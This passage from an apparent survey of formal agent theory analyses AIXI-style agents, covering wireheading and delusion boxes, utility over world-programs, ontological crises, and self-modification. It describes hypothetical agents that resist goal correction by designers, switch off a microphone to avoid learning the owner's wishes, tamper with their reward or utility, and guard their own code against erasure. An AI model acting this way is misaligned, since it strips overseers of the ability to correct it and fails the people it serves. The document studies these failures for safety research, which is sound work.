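These examples are not a general proof. They also make accurate knowledge more valuable than it has to be, because the agent's whole task is to match a hidden bit. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with a correct model does not need to keep observing. If the flips never happened, the blind agent would stay at 100 per cent. Similarly, an agent that had sealed the vault beyond anyone's reach would have no reason to use the delusion box, but it could leave the box on for ever without lowering its utility.

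### Scoring the program behind the percepts

Mennen applies utility directly to AIXI's hypotheses. Everything that happens depends on the program that runs the world and on the agent's actions, so he makes these the arguments of the utility function. In AIXI's decision rule, the rewards stand outside the sum over programs. Mennen moves them inside and replaces them with a utility $u(p,a_{1:m})$:

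$$a_t\in\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{p\,:\,U(p,a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}u(p,a_{1:m})\,2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the universal machine, as before. The percepts still determine which programs remain in the sum, but no longer how good an outcome is. For a program that contains the vault, $u$ can be computed by running the program and checking for the diamond, regardless of what the camera shows.

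Mennen says that with this rule there is "no danger of the agent wireheading". The agent does gain nothing by tampering with its inputs, but it can still exploit errors in $u$. If $u$ identifies diamonds by a pattern that glass also fits, and glass is easier to make, the agent will fill the vault with glass. The designer must also define $u$ for every program, including programs with nothing like a vault or a camera. Houshalter, a commenter on *The Problem with AIXI*, doubted that anyone could write a function that assigns a sensible utility to the state of an arbitrary Turing machine.

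The finite version of Mennen's rule can also ignore what the agent achieves by sacrificing itself. Like AIXI's own rule, it leaves out of the sum any program that stops printing before the horizon. Suppose the agent could save the diamond by throwing itself in front of a thief. If a program stops printing when the agent is destroyed, the diamond survives under that program but adds nothing to the sum. Mennen's version for infinite lifetimes keeps every program that fits the history so far, so it could count the diamond, provided that $u$ covers action sequences that stop.

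| Proposal | What the utility function evaluates | Value of the box in the vault | What the designer must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation-utility agent (Dewey) | The history | 1, unless $U$ penalises the trick | A function on all histories |
| Value learner (Dewey) | The history, averaged over candidate functions | Depends on the candidates and the evidence rule | The candidates and the rule |
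| Value reinforcement learning (Everitt and Hutter) | The state of the world, averaged over candidate functions | Not permitted | Credences over the candidates and a model of honest reward |
| Model-based utility (Hibbard) | Hidden states of the most probable model | 0.2 | A specification to match, and a training utility |
| Utility over programs (Mennen) | The program and the actions | 0.2 | A function on all programs |

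### Hidden states that no evidence can settle

The value of 0.2 holds only if the agent believes that the world contains a diamond. Its percepts may not be enough to determine whether it should believe this.

Suppose that one program, 100 bits long, has a diamond in its hidden state. Another, 103 bits long, has only a picture of a diamond. Both print the same camera images whatever the agent does. Their prior odds are

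$$\frac{2^{-100}}{2^{-103}}\;=\;2^3\;=\;8$$

to 1 in favour of the diamond. Every percept has the same probability under both programs, so the odds stay at 8 to 1 for ever. A different universal machine might shorten the second program by 6 bits, to 97. The odds are then 8 to 1 in favour of the picture, and they stay there for ever too.

This affects what the agent does. Suppose it can swap the contents of the vault for a smaller diamond, which is real under both programs and worth 0.5. Leaving the vault alone is worth 8/9 (about 0.89) on the first machine, so the agent doesn't swap, but only about 0.11 on the second, so it does. Hibbard's agent keeps only the most probable model, so it values leaving the vault alone at 1 on the first machine and 0 on the second, as if it were certain of that model.

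The choice of universal machine does limited harm in pure prediction because data eventually outweigh it. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* cites a proof that AIXI asymptotically learns to predict its environment perfectly. But that result concerns percepts, and an agent can predict every image perfectly with either program. If an agent values hidden states, the choice of machine therefore partly determines the agent's values, and no experience can correct a poor choice.

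The hypotheses in Wyeth and Hutter's version can't distinguish the two programs. If the agent weights semimeasures by their complexity, the programs count as one hypothesis because they give every percept the same probability. A designer who wants the agent to care which program is running has to weight programs individually.

One reply is that real pictures don't behave like diamonds. The agent can scratch the object, weigh it or shine a light through it, and a program that contains only a picture will soon make a wrong prediction. To pass every possible test, the second program would have to calculate what a diamond would do in each one. It would then contain something very close to a simulated diamond, which probably takes more than three extra bits if the rest of the program doesn't use it. This makes the case less common, but the designer must still decide whether a simulated diamond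 is good enough, which is a question about the value of computations.

Another reply is that people can't refute by experiment the hypothesis that the world is a perfect illusion either, and most act on the simpler view that it is real. The designer can give the agent a similar bias by choosing a machine on which ordinary physical theories are short. That seems reasonable, but the agent's concern for real diamonds then rests on the designer's assumption rather than on anything the agent has learned.

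Unbounded utilities make the problem worse. Suppose $u$ counts diamonds, and a program 30 bits longer than the best one adds a billion diamonds that the agent never sees, but only if the agent raises its left arm. The extra bits divide the program's weight by $2^{30}$, or about 1.07 billion, so the unseen diamonds are worth about 0.93 of a diamond in expectation, nearly as much as one certain diamond. A similar program might add diamonds when the agent raises its right arm, but the two effects need not cancel. Mennen assumes that $u$ is bounded, because otherwise the sum over programs might not converge. The bound also limits how much a very improbable program can contribute.

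### Carrying a utility function into a new model

Even if the evidence favours one model, that model may not contain the thing the designer valued. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its designer defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, in which case the agent can no longer calculate its utility. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in a model.

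An agent that values only percepts avoids the crisis, because the set of possible percept sequences stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this solution unsatisfactory because a reward is only a proxy for the changes in the world that the builders want. The crisis is likely to affect most human goals. *Embedded Agency* suggests that everything humans value exists only in high-level models, which contain tables and chairs instead of quarks.

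De Blanc's procedure translates states of the new model into states of the old one, where both models have finitely many hidden states. In the old model, the matrix $T_0^x$ gives the probability of each next state after action $x$, and the matrix $A_0$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. The new model has matrices $T_1^x$ and $A_1$. A map $\phi$ turns each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, goes the other way, though it need not be an exact inverse. If $U$ is the old utility function, the new one is $U\circ\phi$, the expected old utility of the translated state.

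The maps should let each model simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent could translate its state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. De Blanc chooses the maps that make such predictions as accurate as possible, which means minimising

$$\sum_x\Bigl[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Bigr]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

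$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It is zero if two distributions are identical, and large if the second gives a low probability to something common under the first. The last two terms follow de Blanc's verbal description rather than his printed formula, which has an extra map in each term that makes the matrix sizes incompatible.

He tries the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best map from ten runs of a simple search matches the locations as follows:

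| New location | Old location, with its probability |
|---|---|
| Left end | Left end (1) |
| Second | Second (1) |
| Middle | Second (0.503) or third (0.496) |
| Fourth | Third (1) |
| Right end | Right end (1) |

The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as one would expect.

If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the third of the four old locations, the fourth new location would be worth 1 and the middle one 0.496. In effect, the method treats "third" as "next to the right end". A designer who had meant "two steps from the left end" would want the agent to stand in the middle location, and nothing in the old model shows which meaning the designer intended.

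De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't computationally tractable for large models. It doesn't cover continuous models, steps of different lengths, or agents whose sensors change. It also treats uncertainty about the model separately from uncertainty about the state within the model, and he thinks one might want to remove this distinction.

A deeper limit comes from his requirement that only the structure of the models should matter, not the labels on their states. Suppose the old model has a diamond in the vault and the new one has a picture. If their states correspond one to one, with the same transitions and the same images, the map from picture to diamond scores a perfect zero, and the agent values the picture exactly as it valued the diamond. Carrying the old value over is right when the agent learns that diamonds consist of quarks, since they are still diamonds, but wrong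 when it learns that the diamond was a fake. The procedure can't distinguish these discoveries if both preserve the structure of the old model.

The crisis arises at different times in the other proposals. In Hibbard's design it can recur whenever the most probable model changes, because the agent has to match its specification to the new model. Mennen's agent never has to translate anything, since $u$ already covers every program, but its designer has to solve the whole problem before switching it on. De Blanc's preferred use of his method is similar, with the designer defining utility on one comprehensible model and translating it automatically to all the others in advance.

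### Whether a utility function over inputs can be right

In his comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, jimrandomh argued that a utility function over a sensory channel is either wrong or has "a second induction system hidden inside it", and he considered the situation unrecoverable. His argument applies to any designer who returns to inputs because of the difficulties above.

Histories with actions give the designer more to work with than a bare sensory channel, and they make the second half of the dilemma precise. Take any utility $u(p,a)$ over programs and actions, and define a utility over complete histories by

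$$\bar u(h)\;=\;\sum_p w_p(h)\,u(p,a)$$

where $a$ is the sequence of actions in $h$ and $w_p(h)$ is the share of program $p$ among the programs that fit $h$. An agent that maximises $\bar u$ makes the same choices as Mennen's agent, because multiplying the probability of $h$ by these shares gives back the weights of the individual programs. In the vault, $\bar u$ gives an average of 0.2 to histories in which the agent used the box, however convincing the picture.

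A utility function over histories can therefore be right, but calculating $w_p(h)$ requires inferring from the percepts which program is running. That inference is the second induction system that jimrandomh described. A simpler function, such as one that checks for diamonds in the final image, falls under the first half of the dilemma.

If the two systems share a prior, the duplication wastes effort but changes no decision, so "unrecoverable" is too strong. If their priors differ, the agent can gain by producing evidence. Suppose the planning system gives a probability of 0.9 that the diamond is real, and the one inside the utility function gives 0.5. A laboratory test would settle the question without affecting the diamond. The history is worth 0.5 without the test and an expected 0.9 with it, because the planning system gives a favourable result a probability of 0.9. The agent would therefore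 give up as much as 0.4 in utility for a test that improves nothing in the vault. With a shared prior of 0.9, the history is worth 0.9 either way, so the agent gains nothing from the test.

A value learner also has two sets of beliefs, one for predicting histories and one for judging what those histories reveal about its values. If the two disagree, the agent can seek flattering evidence in the same way. The restriction in value reinforcement learning prevents this by requiring both sets to give the same prediction of the evidence.

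The rewriting as $\bar u$ also bears on Wyeth and Hutter's claim that their framework subsumes Mennen's and Hibbard's. Their proof that an optimal policy exists covers only continuous utility functions, which events in the distant future hardly affect. Suppose $u$ is 1 if the vault held a diamond on the first day and 0 otherwise, and an inspector may report on this at any later step or never. However long the agent has waited, the next percept could move $\bar u$ close to 1 or close to 0, so $\bar u$ isn't continuous, even though $u$ concerns only the first day. Mennen's condition is that, for each program, utility converges whenever the action sequences do, and $u$ satisfies it because it doesn't depend on the actions. Wyeth and Hutter's framework can therefore represent this goal as $\bar u$, but their existence theorem doesn't apply to it.

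## Specifying how the agent judges changes to its own code and goals

A utility function over the world guides an agent only as long as the agent keeps it. An agent with robot arms or a network connection might reach the computer it runs on and change its own program or goal. AIXI's decision rule has no term for such a change, and Bensinger calls the resulting fault non-self-improvement.

### Why a fixed policy makes upgrades worthless

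AIXI chooses its present action on the assumption that it will also choose the best action at every later step. Suppose an approximation of AIXI makes the same assumption but runs on a slow chip, with 100 steps left. Because the chip is slow, its choices earn a reward of only 0.5 per step, while the best choices would earn 0.9. Installing a second processor would take ten steps without reward, then raise its reward to 0.8 per step.

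| Option | What the agent expects | What it would get |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the slow chip | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 100 × 0.5 = 50 |
| Install the processor | 90 × 0.9 = 81 | 90 × 0.8 = 72 |

The agent therefore refuses the upgrade. For the same reason, it won't spend a step cleaning dust off the chip, even if the dust is about to ruin its choices. Experience doesn't correct the forecast of 0.9, because Bayes' rule only revises the agent's hypotheses about how the environment responds to each action. A faster chip changes which actions the agent takes, but not how the environment responds to them.

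An exact AIXI would be right to refuse a new processor, since it already has unlimited computing power. But it would still ignore damage. In a comment on his essay *Failures of an embodied AIXI*, the AI researcher Nate Soares argues that AIXItl might notice that its memory matches its reasoning, yet wouldn't pay a penny to stop a cosmic ray from corrupting that memory.

### Actions that choose the next policy or goal

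Before the agent can judge changes to its own code and goals, the designer has to represent them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, split each action into two parts. The first part, $\check a_t$, affects the world. The second specifies either the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that will choose the next action or the utility function $u_{t+1}$ that the agent will have next. If the agent specifies its current policy or utility function, it makes no change to itself.

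A policy assigns an action to every history, so there are always more policies than actions. Some policies must therefore lack names, because choosing each named policy takes a separate action. Changing the policy and changing the utility function are nearly interchangeable, because any policy is optimal for a utility function that gives 1 for obeying it and 0 otherwise.

The model covers deliberate edits and also accidents, such as a Mars rover driving into a rock and damaging its computer. It excludes ordinary learning. An agent that acts differently after new evidence may still be following the same policy, because a policy already specifies how to act after every possible history.

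Everitt and colleagues let the agent make any named change to itself at any time, which is more freedom than a real agent would have. They also assume that it knows what each change does. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, are discounted by $\gamma$ per step, and depend only on percepts and the part of each action that affects the world. The agent also believes that its percepts don't depend on which changes it has made. Both the utilities and the beliefs are therefore "modification-independent".

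### Three ways to score a change

A value function needs a goal to score later steps and a policy to predict what the agent will do in them. With $h'$ for the history after the next percept, Everitt and colleagues define three versions:

$$Q^{\text{he},\pi}(ha_t)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_{t+1}(h')+\gamma V^{\text{he},\pi}(h')\bigr]$$

$$Q_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(ha_t)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_t(h')+\gamma V_t^{\text{ig},\pi}(h')\bigr]$$

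$$Q_t^{\text{re}}(ha_t)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[u_t(h')+\gamma V_t^{\text{re},\pi_{t+1}}(h')\bigr]$$

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the goal it will have at that step. The ignorant agent scores every step with its current goal and assumes it will keep following its current policy. The realistic agent also uses its current goal, but predicts its later actions from the policy it will have then.

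For example, suppose an agent's current course scores 0.6 per step under its present goal. If the agent adopted a goal that is always satisfied, it would stop trying, and its behaviour would then score 0.1 per step under the original goal.

| Agent | Goal that scores later steps | Policy it expects to follow | No change | Adopting the satisfied goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Later | Present | 0.6 | 1 |
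| Ignorant | Present | Present | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | Present | Later | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The hedonistic agent changes its goal, the ignorant agent is indifferent, and the realistic agent refuses. In each case the designer gets 0.1 per step if the agent makes the change and 0.6 if it doesn't.

**The hedonistic agent.** Theorem 14 assumes the agent can adopt a utility function $u'$ that always returns 1. A policy that selects $u'$ at every step is then optimal, whatever actions the agent takes in the world. Every later step scores 1, so the total is $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most any policy can reach. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program with a bug in its text interface that lets it submit a command instead of a move. The command replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, so playing well no longer affects its utility.

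Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem holds even if this agent correctly predicts its later policy, because whatever that policy does will score well under the later goal. In their view, the worst result is an agent that cares only about surviving to keep receiving its score, although it might instead become indifferent to being shut down. Unlike the chess program, an agent with a delusion box falsifies its evidence and leaves its goal unchanged.

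Theorem 15 concerns two policies that are identical except that they make different changes to the agent after one particular history. If the utility function, the beliefs and all available policies are modification-independent, the ignorant value function gives both policies the same value, because it does not depend on the policy that the change installs. Any small side benefit can therefore determine which policy the agent chooses. If adopting the satisfied goal also brought an extra reward of 0.01, the ignorant agent would adopt it and lose 0.5 at every step afterwards.

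AIXI is an agent of this kind, and the ignorant value function reproduces its indifference to damage and its refusal of the upgrade. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent could have a correct model of self-modification and still use this value function. Telling the agent about its hardware therefore affects its choices only if its planning uses the information.

### Why a realistic agent keeps its goal

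Theorem 16 concerns an agent whose first policy, $\pi_1$, maximises the realistic value under its first goal, $u_1$. If the beliefs and $u_1$ are modification-independent, then at every step of the history that actually occurs,

$$Q_1^{\text{re}}\bigl(h\,\pi_t(h)\bigr)\;=\;Q_1^{\text{re}}\bigl(h\,\pi_1(h)\bigr)$$

The agent's current policy $\pi_t$ chooses an action as good for the original goal as the one its initial policy $\pi_1$ would have chosen, no matter how many times the agent has rewritten itself.

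The proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers a successor policy that would act badly after one particular percept. If this percept has probability 0.001 and the bad action lowers utility by 20, adopting the successor lowers expected utility by 0.02, before discounting. Keeping $\pi_1$ avoids this loss and, by assumption, produces the same percepts. Adopting the successor is therefore not optimal, so the agent doesn't do it. The argument requires every percept to have positive probability, because a mistake that could never occur would not lower expected utility.

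Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion for an agent that changes itself only if the change strictly increases its value. His agent never modifies its utility function or its discount. But Everitt and colleagues point out that the result also holds for ignorant agents, which stay as they are because they see no gain in any change. That gives little protection against accidents. In the laboratory example, an ignorant agent still gains an expected 3 by dropping the anvil, because the gain comes from the world part of the action and the agent ignores the damage to its policy. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties at random.

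The designer therefore doesn't have to punish self-modification in the utility function. This is useful because some changes do no harm, such as a rewrite that makes the same decisions faster. The theorem also leaves some dangers in place:

- It covers only histories that the agent's own choices can produce. A successor could be programmed to wreck the laboratory after an action it never takes, at no expected cost. If a fault then caused that action, the agent would wreck the laboratory.
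- It protects $u_1$ whether or not $u_1$ is any good. An agent whose goal is reward keeps that goal and still seizes its reward circuit.

The theorem is also of little use for judging upgrades, because it assumes the initial policy is already optimal. A limited agent could apply the realistic rule to the second processor and compare 72 with 50, but it would have to estimate both numbers.

### What the same rule makes the agent resist

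A realistic agent treats a correction like any other change. Suppose the designer discovers a mistake in $u_1$ and wants to replace it. If the agent's behaviour after the replacement scores 0.1 under its present goal, the agent resists, just as it refused the satisfied goal. Everitt and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of the design. The agent lacks "corrigibility", a willingness to let people correct it.

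A realistic agent may also stop learning what its owner wants. In the earlier vault example, the owner is equally likely to want the diamond kept or sold, and the agent can keep it with probability 0.9. Suppose the agent's present goal is to keep the diamond, but the designer overwrites that goal with whatever the owner says. If the agent continues to listen, it will end up selling half the time, so listening is worth 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 under its present goal. Turning off its microphone is worth 0.9, so the agent turns it off. Dewey's value learner avoids this because its utility function covers both possible goals from the start, so it prefers asking the owner to keeping the diamond without asking.

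The agent may also remove its own habit of exploring. If a designer makes it take a random action on one step in 20, and these actions earn an average reward of 0.2 instead of 0.6, exploring lowers its average reward by 0.02 per step. The agent would therefore do better without exploring, according to its current beliefs. But exploration was supposed to reveal errors in those beliefs.

A designer thus has to choose between an agent that accepts every change to its goal and one that rejects every change that matters, unless the goal itself specifies which corrections to accept. Everitt and colleagues leave finding a good goal to other work.

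### Judging a successor with limited computing power

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) questions whether the argument for goal preservation carries over to agents embedded in their environment. One reason for doubt is that small errors of judgement can accumulate. Suppose an agent can't detect a loss in value of 1 per cent or less, and each successor it approves is 1 per cent worse than the last. After 100 changes, the agent retains $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, of the original value. Theorem 16 excludes this case because its agent detects every loss, however small.

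The agent also has to learn which of its actions change it. Everitt and colleagues assume it already knows this and name dropping that assumption as an important next step. In *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, Hibbard proposes agents that learn models of their own calculations of future value. A change may also be a by-product of thinking. According to *Embedded Agency*, an agent like Emmy might unintentionally start other optimisers as subroutines, and these could work against her goals.

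A stricter approach requires proof. The Gödel machine, designed by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite raises its expected utility. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, study agents that approve a change only with a proof, and find that self-reference makes this difficult. If the agent's successor will also act only on what it can prove from the same axioms, the agent would like to know that whatever those axioms prove is true before approving it. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot in general prove that about itself. An agent whose reasoning is too weak rejects obviously good changes, while one whose reasoning is too strong becomes inconsistent, can prove anything and may approve obviously bad changes.

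### Environments that read the agent's code

Modification-independence requires that the environment's responses depend only on the agent's actions, not on its program. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, drop this requirement and give the environment read-only access to the agent's description. They use a thought experiment, the "simpleton gambit", to ask whether various agents would change themselves to their own detriment.

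LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes an environment that offers the agent more reward than it could get in any other way, provided it turns itself into a simpleton that can only repeat some default action. An agent that maximises reward accepts, because the simpleton will receive more reward than the intelligent agent could have earned.

A mistake about the offer is costly. Suppose that work pays 0.6 per step, a genuine offer pays 1 per step and a simpleton without an offer gets 0.1. With credence $p$ that the offer is genuine, the agent accepts if

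$$p+0.1\,(1-p)>0.6,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac59$$

If the agent had 100 steps left and could test the offer for one unrewarded step and then change back, a credence of about 1.5 per cent would be enough. An ignorant agent would accept at any credence above zero, because it expects to keep working at 0.6 if the offer is false.

Orseau and Ring compare reward-maximising, goal-seeking, predictive and knowledge-seeking agents. The agents' utility functions suggest that any of them could accept a change to its program if the environment offered what it values in return. A goal-seeking agent would want a quick and certain route to its goal, and a predictive agent would want observations that are easy to predict. A knowledge-seeking agent would want more surprising data than it could collect by its own experiments. An agent whose only aim is to keep its original program would refuse any such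 change.

### Environments that can erase the agent's code

In the companion paper on delusion, Ring and Orseau let the environment write to the agent's program as well as read it. The program is part of the environment, but an infinitely fast external device runs it. Each action now includes a proposed program for the next step. The environment returns an observation $o''$ together with the program $c$ that will actually run, which may differ from the proposal. The initial program values an action as

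$$v_t(h,a)\;=\sum_{o=\langle o'',c\rangle}\rho(o\mid ha)\,\bigl[\,w(t,|h'|)\,u(h')+v_t(h',c(h'))\,\bigr]$$

where $\rho$ gives the agent's beliefs, $w$ weights later steps and $h'=hao$ is the extended history. The important term is $c(h')$, the action that the next program will choose. If the environment installs a simpleton, the agent counts only what the simpleton will achieve. This is the realistic value function again.

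Ring and Orseau add a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at each step if its program is still the original and 0 otherwise. They argue that it will stop exploring in some environments. In their example, action 1 is safe, while action 0 deletes the program for one step and restores it at the next. Once the agent gives enough weight to the hypothesis that the actions work this way, it never tries action 0 again. If action 0 later became the only defence against permanent erasure, the agent would not find out. A loss it can survive therefore makes this agent too timid, whereas the selection effect in learning about death made survivors too bold in some environments.

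The survival agent should normally avoid the delusion box, since false observations don't help it see threats. But if an environment attacked agents that left the box off, the optimal survival agent would use it.

In the special case described earlier, a reward-maximising agent that can set its own reward behaved exactly like a survival agent. Ring and Orseau describe a similar case for prediction. As long as the program is intact, the box supplies a sequence that the agent can predict perfectly. A simpleton would relay the real world's output, which is complicated and leads to many prediction errors. The prediction-seeking agent therefore also has to protect its code, though every look at the world risks a wrong prediction.

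The argument that the knowledge-seeking agent wants more than survival uses a simpler agent, which gets utility whenever an observation surprises it. The simpler agent has to be intelligent to be surprised, but even an intelligent agent can have a step with no surprise.

These arguments concern optimal agents that know their environment, and the equivalences depend on what the simpleton does. If the simpleton sometimes earned a high reward, a reward-maximising agent would have less reason to guard its code. The external device is also an idealisation, because nothing can damage it. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) removes the device and has the environment compute the agent within limits of time and space.

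### Soares's embodied games

Soares makes the difficulty concrete with Botworld, a cellular automaton, meaning a grid whose cells change at each step by fixed rules. Robots in the grid run programs stored in their own registers, where other robots can inspect them. Soares asks how AIXItl would do as the program of such a robot. His main example is a precommitment game, which an agent can win only by modifying itself. A minimal game of this type, with made-up payoffs, has three steps:

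1. The player holds a coin worth 1. It may rewrite its program, if its wiring allows.
2. A second robot, Omega, reads the player's program. If the program will hand over the coin at step 3, Omega gives the player an item worth 10.
3. The player's current program runs, and either keeps the coin or hands it over.

A player that installs the program "hand over the coin" ends with 10. A player that replans at every step would keep the coin at step 3, since Omega has already acted by then. Omega sees this in the player's program and gives it nothing, so the player ends with 1.

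The game also shows why Theorem 16 needs its assumption about percepts. At step 3, the winning player's new program gives away a coin that its original policy would have kept, so the two actions are not equally good and the theorem's equation fails. Adopting the program was still the best choice because Omega's gift depended on it, so a realistic agent that knew Omega's rule would adopt it.

AIXItl's result depends on how the engineers connect it to the robot. If its output controls only the motors, it can't rewrite its program and ends with 1. If its output goes into the program registers, its first action replaces AIXItl. Soares objects that the successor is no longer AIXItl, so the useful theorems about AIXItl don't apply to it. The successor might not even have a model of its environment.

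Alex Mennen replied that such a robot would probably replace itself with something useless, but that any agent without detailed initial knowledge would do the same. On this view, Soares's example player wins because its author knew the rules. A learner might also win if rewriting itself were too hard to do by accident before it had learned enough.

Another commenter proposed a wrapper. AIXItl runs on a virtual machine and outputs a program for the robot, in a language whose programs always halt. The wrapper saves a backup, runs the program and then reloads AIXItl. In the minimal game, AIXItl could output a program that stays in control until it has handed over the coin, which would satisfy Omega. The commenter conceded that the agent still wouldn't understand that it might die, that the environment could interfere with the backup, and that a stricter Omega might forbid backups.

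### Whether failed hypotheses correct the problem

The commenters' broader reply concerns Solomonoff induction. Some of the programs AIXI considers simulate a physical world containing a robot that runs something very close to AIXI. One commenter argued that if such a robot exists, these programs will gain weight as other programs make wrong predictions, and AIXI will learn that the robot exists. The simulation can continue after the robot is destroyed, but people can also predict events after their own deaths.

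Soares answered that his point was that even a working AIXItl would not be an ideal agent, not that Solomonoff induction fails to learn such facts. The minimal game supports him. Even if AIXItl played a thousand times, discarded every false hypothesis and learned Omega's rule perfectly, it would still end each game with 1, because its output is connected only to the motors and none of its actions changes its program.

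The reply is stronger in the cosmic ray case, where the agent could take an action that helps, such as putting up a shield. But as with the magnet on the chip, whether the bad hypotheses fail depends on which action the agent records. If it records the corrupted action as its own, programs that treat the ray as harmless lose no weight. If it records the action it would have chosen, as Wyeth's modified AIXI does, those programs fail and the agent can learn to put up the shield. Soares grants that AIXI might learn to avoid bit flips if lower rewards always happened to follow them, but denies that this holds in every game.

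The commenter who defended the induction later located the Cartesian boundary at the simulated robot's output wire, where the agent's action sets the voltage from outside the simulation. If a laser cuts the simulated robot in half, the wire between its input and output stops working, but the simulation still puts the agent's chosen action on the output. The commenter afterwards wondered whether AIXI might instead reject actions that disagree with the simulated output wire. AIXI's standard rule has no such check, because it considers every action at every step and takes the one with the highest value.

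## Placing the agent within its own hypothesis class

AIXI can't check its actions against the simulated robot's output wire because its hypotheses take actions as inputs and never predict them. Suppose one hypothesis includes a chip that runs the agent's program and correctly predicts the agent's next 20 actions, each of which is 0 or 1. If hypotheses had to predict actions, this one's weight would grow by a factor of $2^{20}$, or about a million, relative to one that treated the actions as coin tosses. AIXI gives it no extra weight for these predictions because it updates only on how well hypotheses predict percepts. The agent could learn every detail of the chip and still have no evidence that the chip produces its own choices.

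### Why AIXI is not one of its own hypotheses

Making the hypotheses predict actions would not be enough, because none of them could predict AIXI's actions exactly. To predict the next percept, AIXI has to determine what every program in its class will print, including programs that may never print anything. This takes a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any ordinary program will finish, and the programs in AIXI's class don't have one. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, point out that giving them one wouldn't help, because a halting oracle works only on machines without halting oracles, so AIXI would then need a stronger oracle than its hypotheses have.

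Another argument shows that no program in the class can compute Solomonoff's predictor. If one could, then a program in the class could run the predictor and always print the bit to which the predictor gave the lower probability. The predictor would never give the correct bit a probability above 1/2, which contradicts the fact that Solomonoff's method learns to predict every computable sequence.

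A program can contain an approximation of AIXI, and any physical version of AIXI would itself be an approximation. But none of the exact agent's hypotheses contains the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter call this situation unrealizable because a process outside the hypothesis class generates part of the history. The usual guarantees of accurate prediction don't cover that part.

### Joint AIXI

The most direct remedy is to treat the actions and percepts as a single sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots$ and predict all of it with one universal distribution, $\xi_U$. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no detailed analysis and provided one. Their agent, joint AIXI, predicts the next percept by

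$$\xi^U(e_t\mid ha_t)\;=\;\sum_i w_i(ha_t)\,\nu_i(e_t\mid ha_t),\qquad w_i(ha_t)\;=\;\frac{w_i\,\nu_i(ha_t)}{\xi_U(ha_t)}$$

Each $\nu_i$ is now a semimeasure over the whole sequence, so its weight depends on how well it predicted the actions. The hypothesis about the chip therefore gets its factor of a million.

The weights also depend on the action $a_t$ that the agent is only considering. Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, that the chip is sound and that it is damaged. If the chip is sound, the agent takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and gets a reward of 1 whatever it does. If the chip is damaged, it takes action 1 with probability 0.1 and gets 0 whatever it does. AIXI values both actions at 0.5. Joint AIXI values action 1 at 0.9 and action 0 at 0.1, because taking action 1 would be evidence that the chip is sound, although neither action affects the chip. Choosing this way is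 called evidential decision theory, whereas causal decision theory counts only an action's effects.

**The copying environment.** Wyeth and Hutter test the agent in an environment that returns the action as the reward, so that $e_t=a_t$. AIXI learns this easily, since the copying program is short and gives every percept probability 1. For joint AIXI, Theorem 7 says there is an infinite sequence of actions along which the total probability of the correct percepts goes to zero:

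$$\xi^U(a_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})\;\to\;0$$

This happens because at infinitely many steps the agent gives the correct percept a probability below some fixed number less than 1. If that number is 0.9, the probability it gives the whole sequence is below 35 per cent after ten such steps and below 0.003 per cent after 100. The probability AIXI gives the sequence never falls below the weight it gave the copying program at the start. So no constant $c>0$ makes $\xi^U$ at least $c$ times AIXI's mixture everywhere (Theorem 8).

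Solomonoff normalisation corrects these predictions. Theorem 10 shows that the normalised distribution eventually predicts any bits that a computable rule determines from the preceding bits, even if an adversary chooses the other bits. Theorem 11 applies this result to agents. If the environment is deterministic and never stops producing percepts, the normalised probability of the correct percept goes to 1 for every sequence of actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments with random outcomes, but the question is open.

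Together, the theorems show that the agent's predictions go wrong in the copying environment because some probability is missing. Rescaling is enough to correct them, so the wrong percept must already have almost no probability. At a bad step, the agent might give 0.9 to the correct percept, almost nothing to the wrong one, and leave 0.1 unassigned. If missing probability means death, joint AIXI repeatedly expects a 10 per cent chance of dying in a safe environment. Normalisation removes these false predictions of death, but it also removes any correct ones.

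Theorem 7 doesn't show that joint AIXI would fail. Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions because they have no useful guarantee about how the agent chooses them, and the agent might never produce the harmful sequence. That sequence has to be uncomputable, but the agent might still produce it, since its choices are probably uncomputable too.

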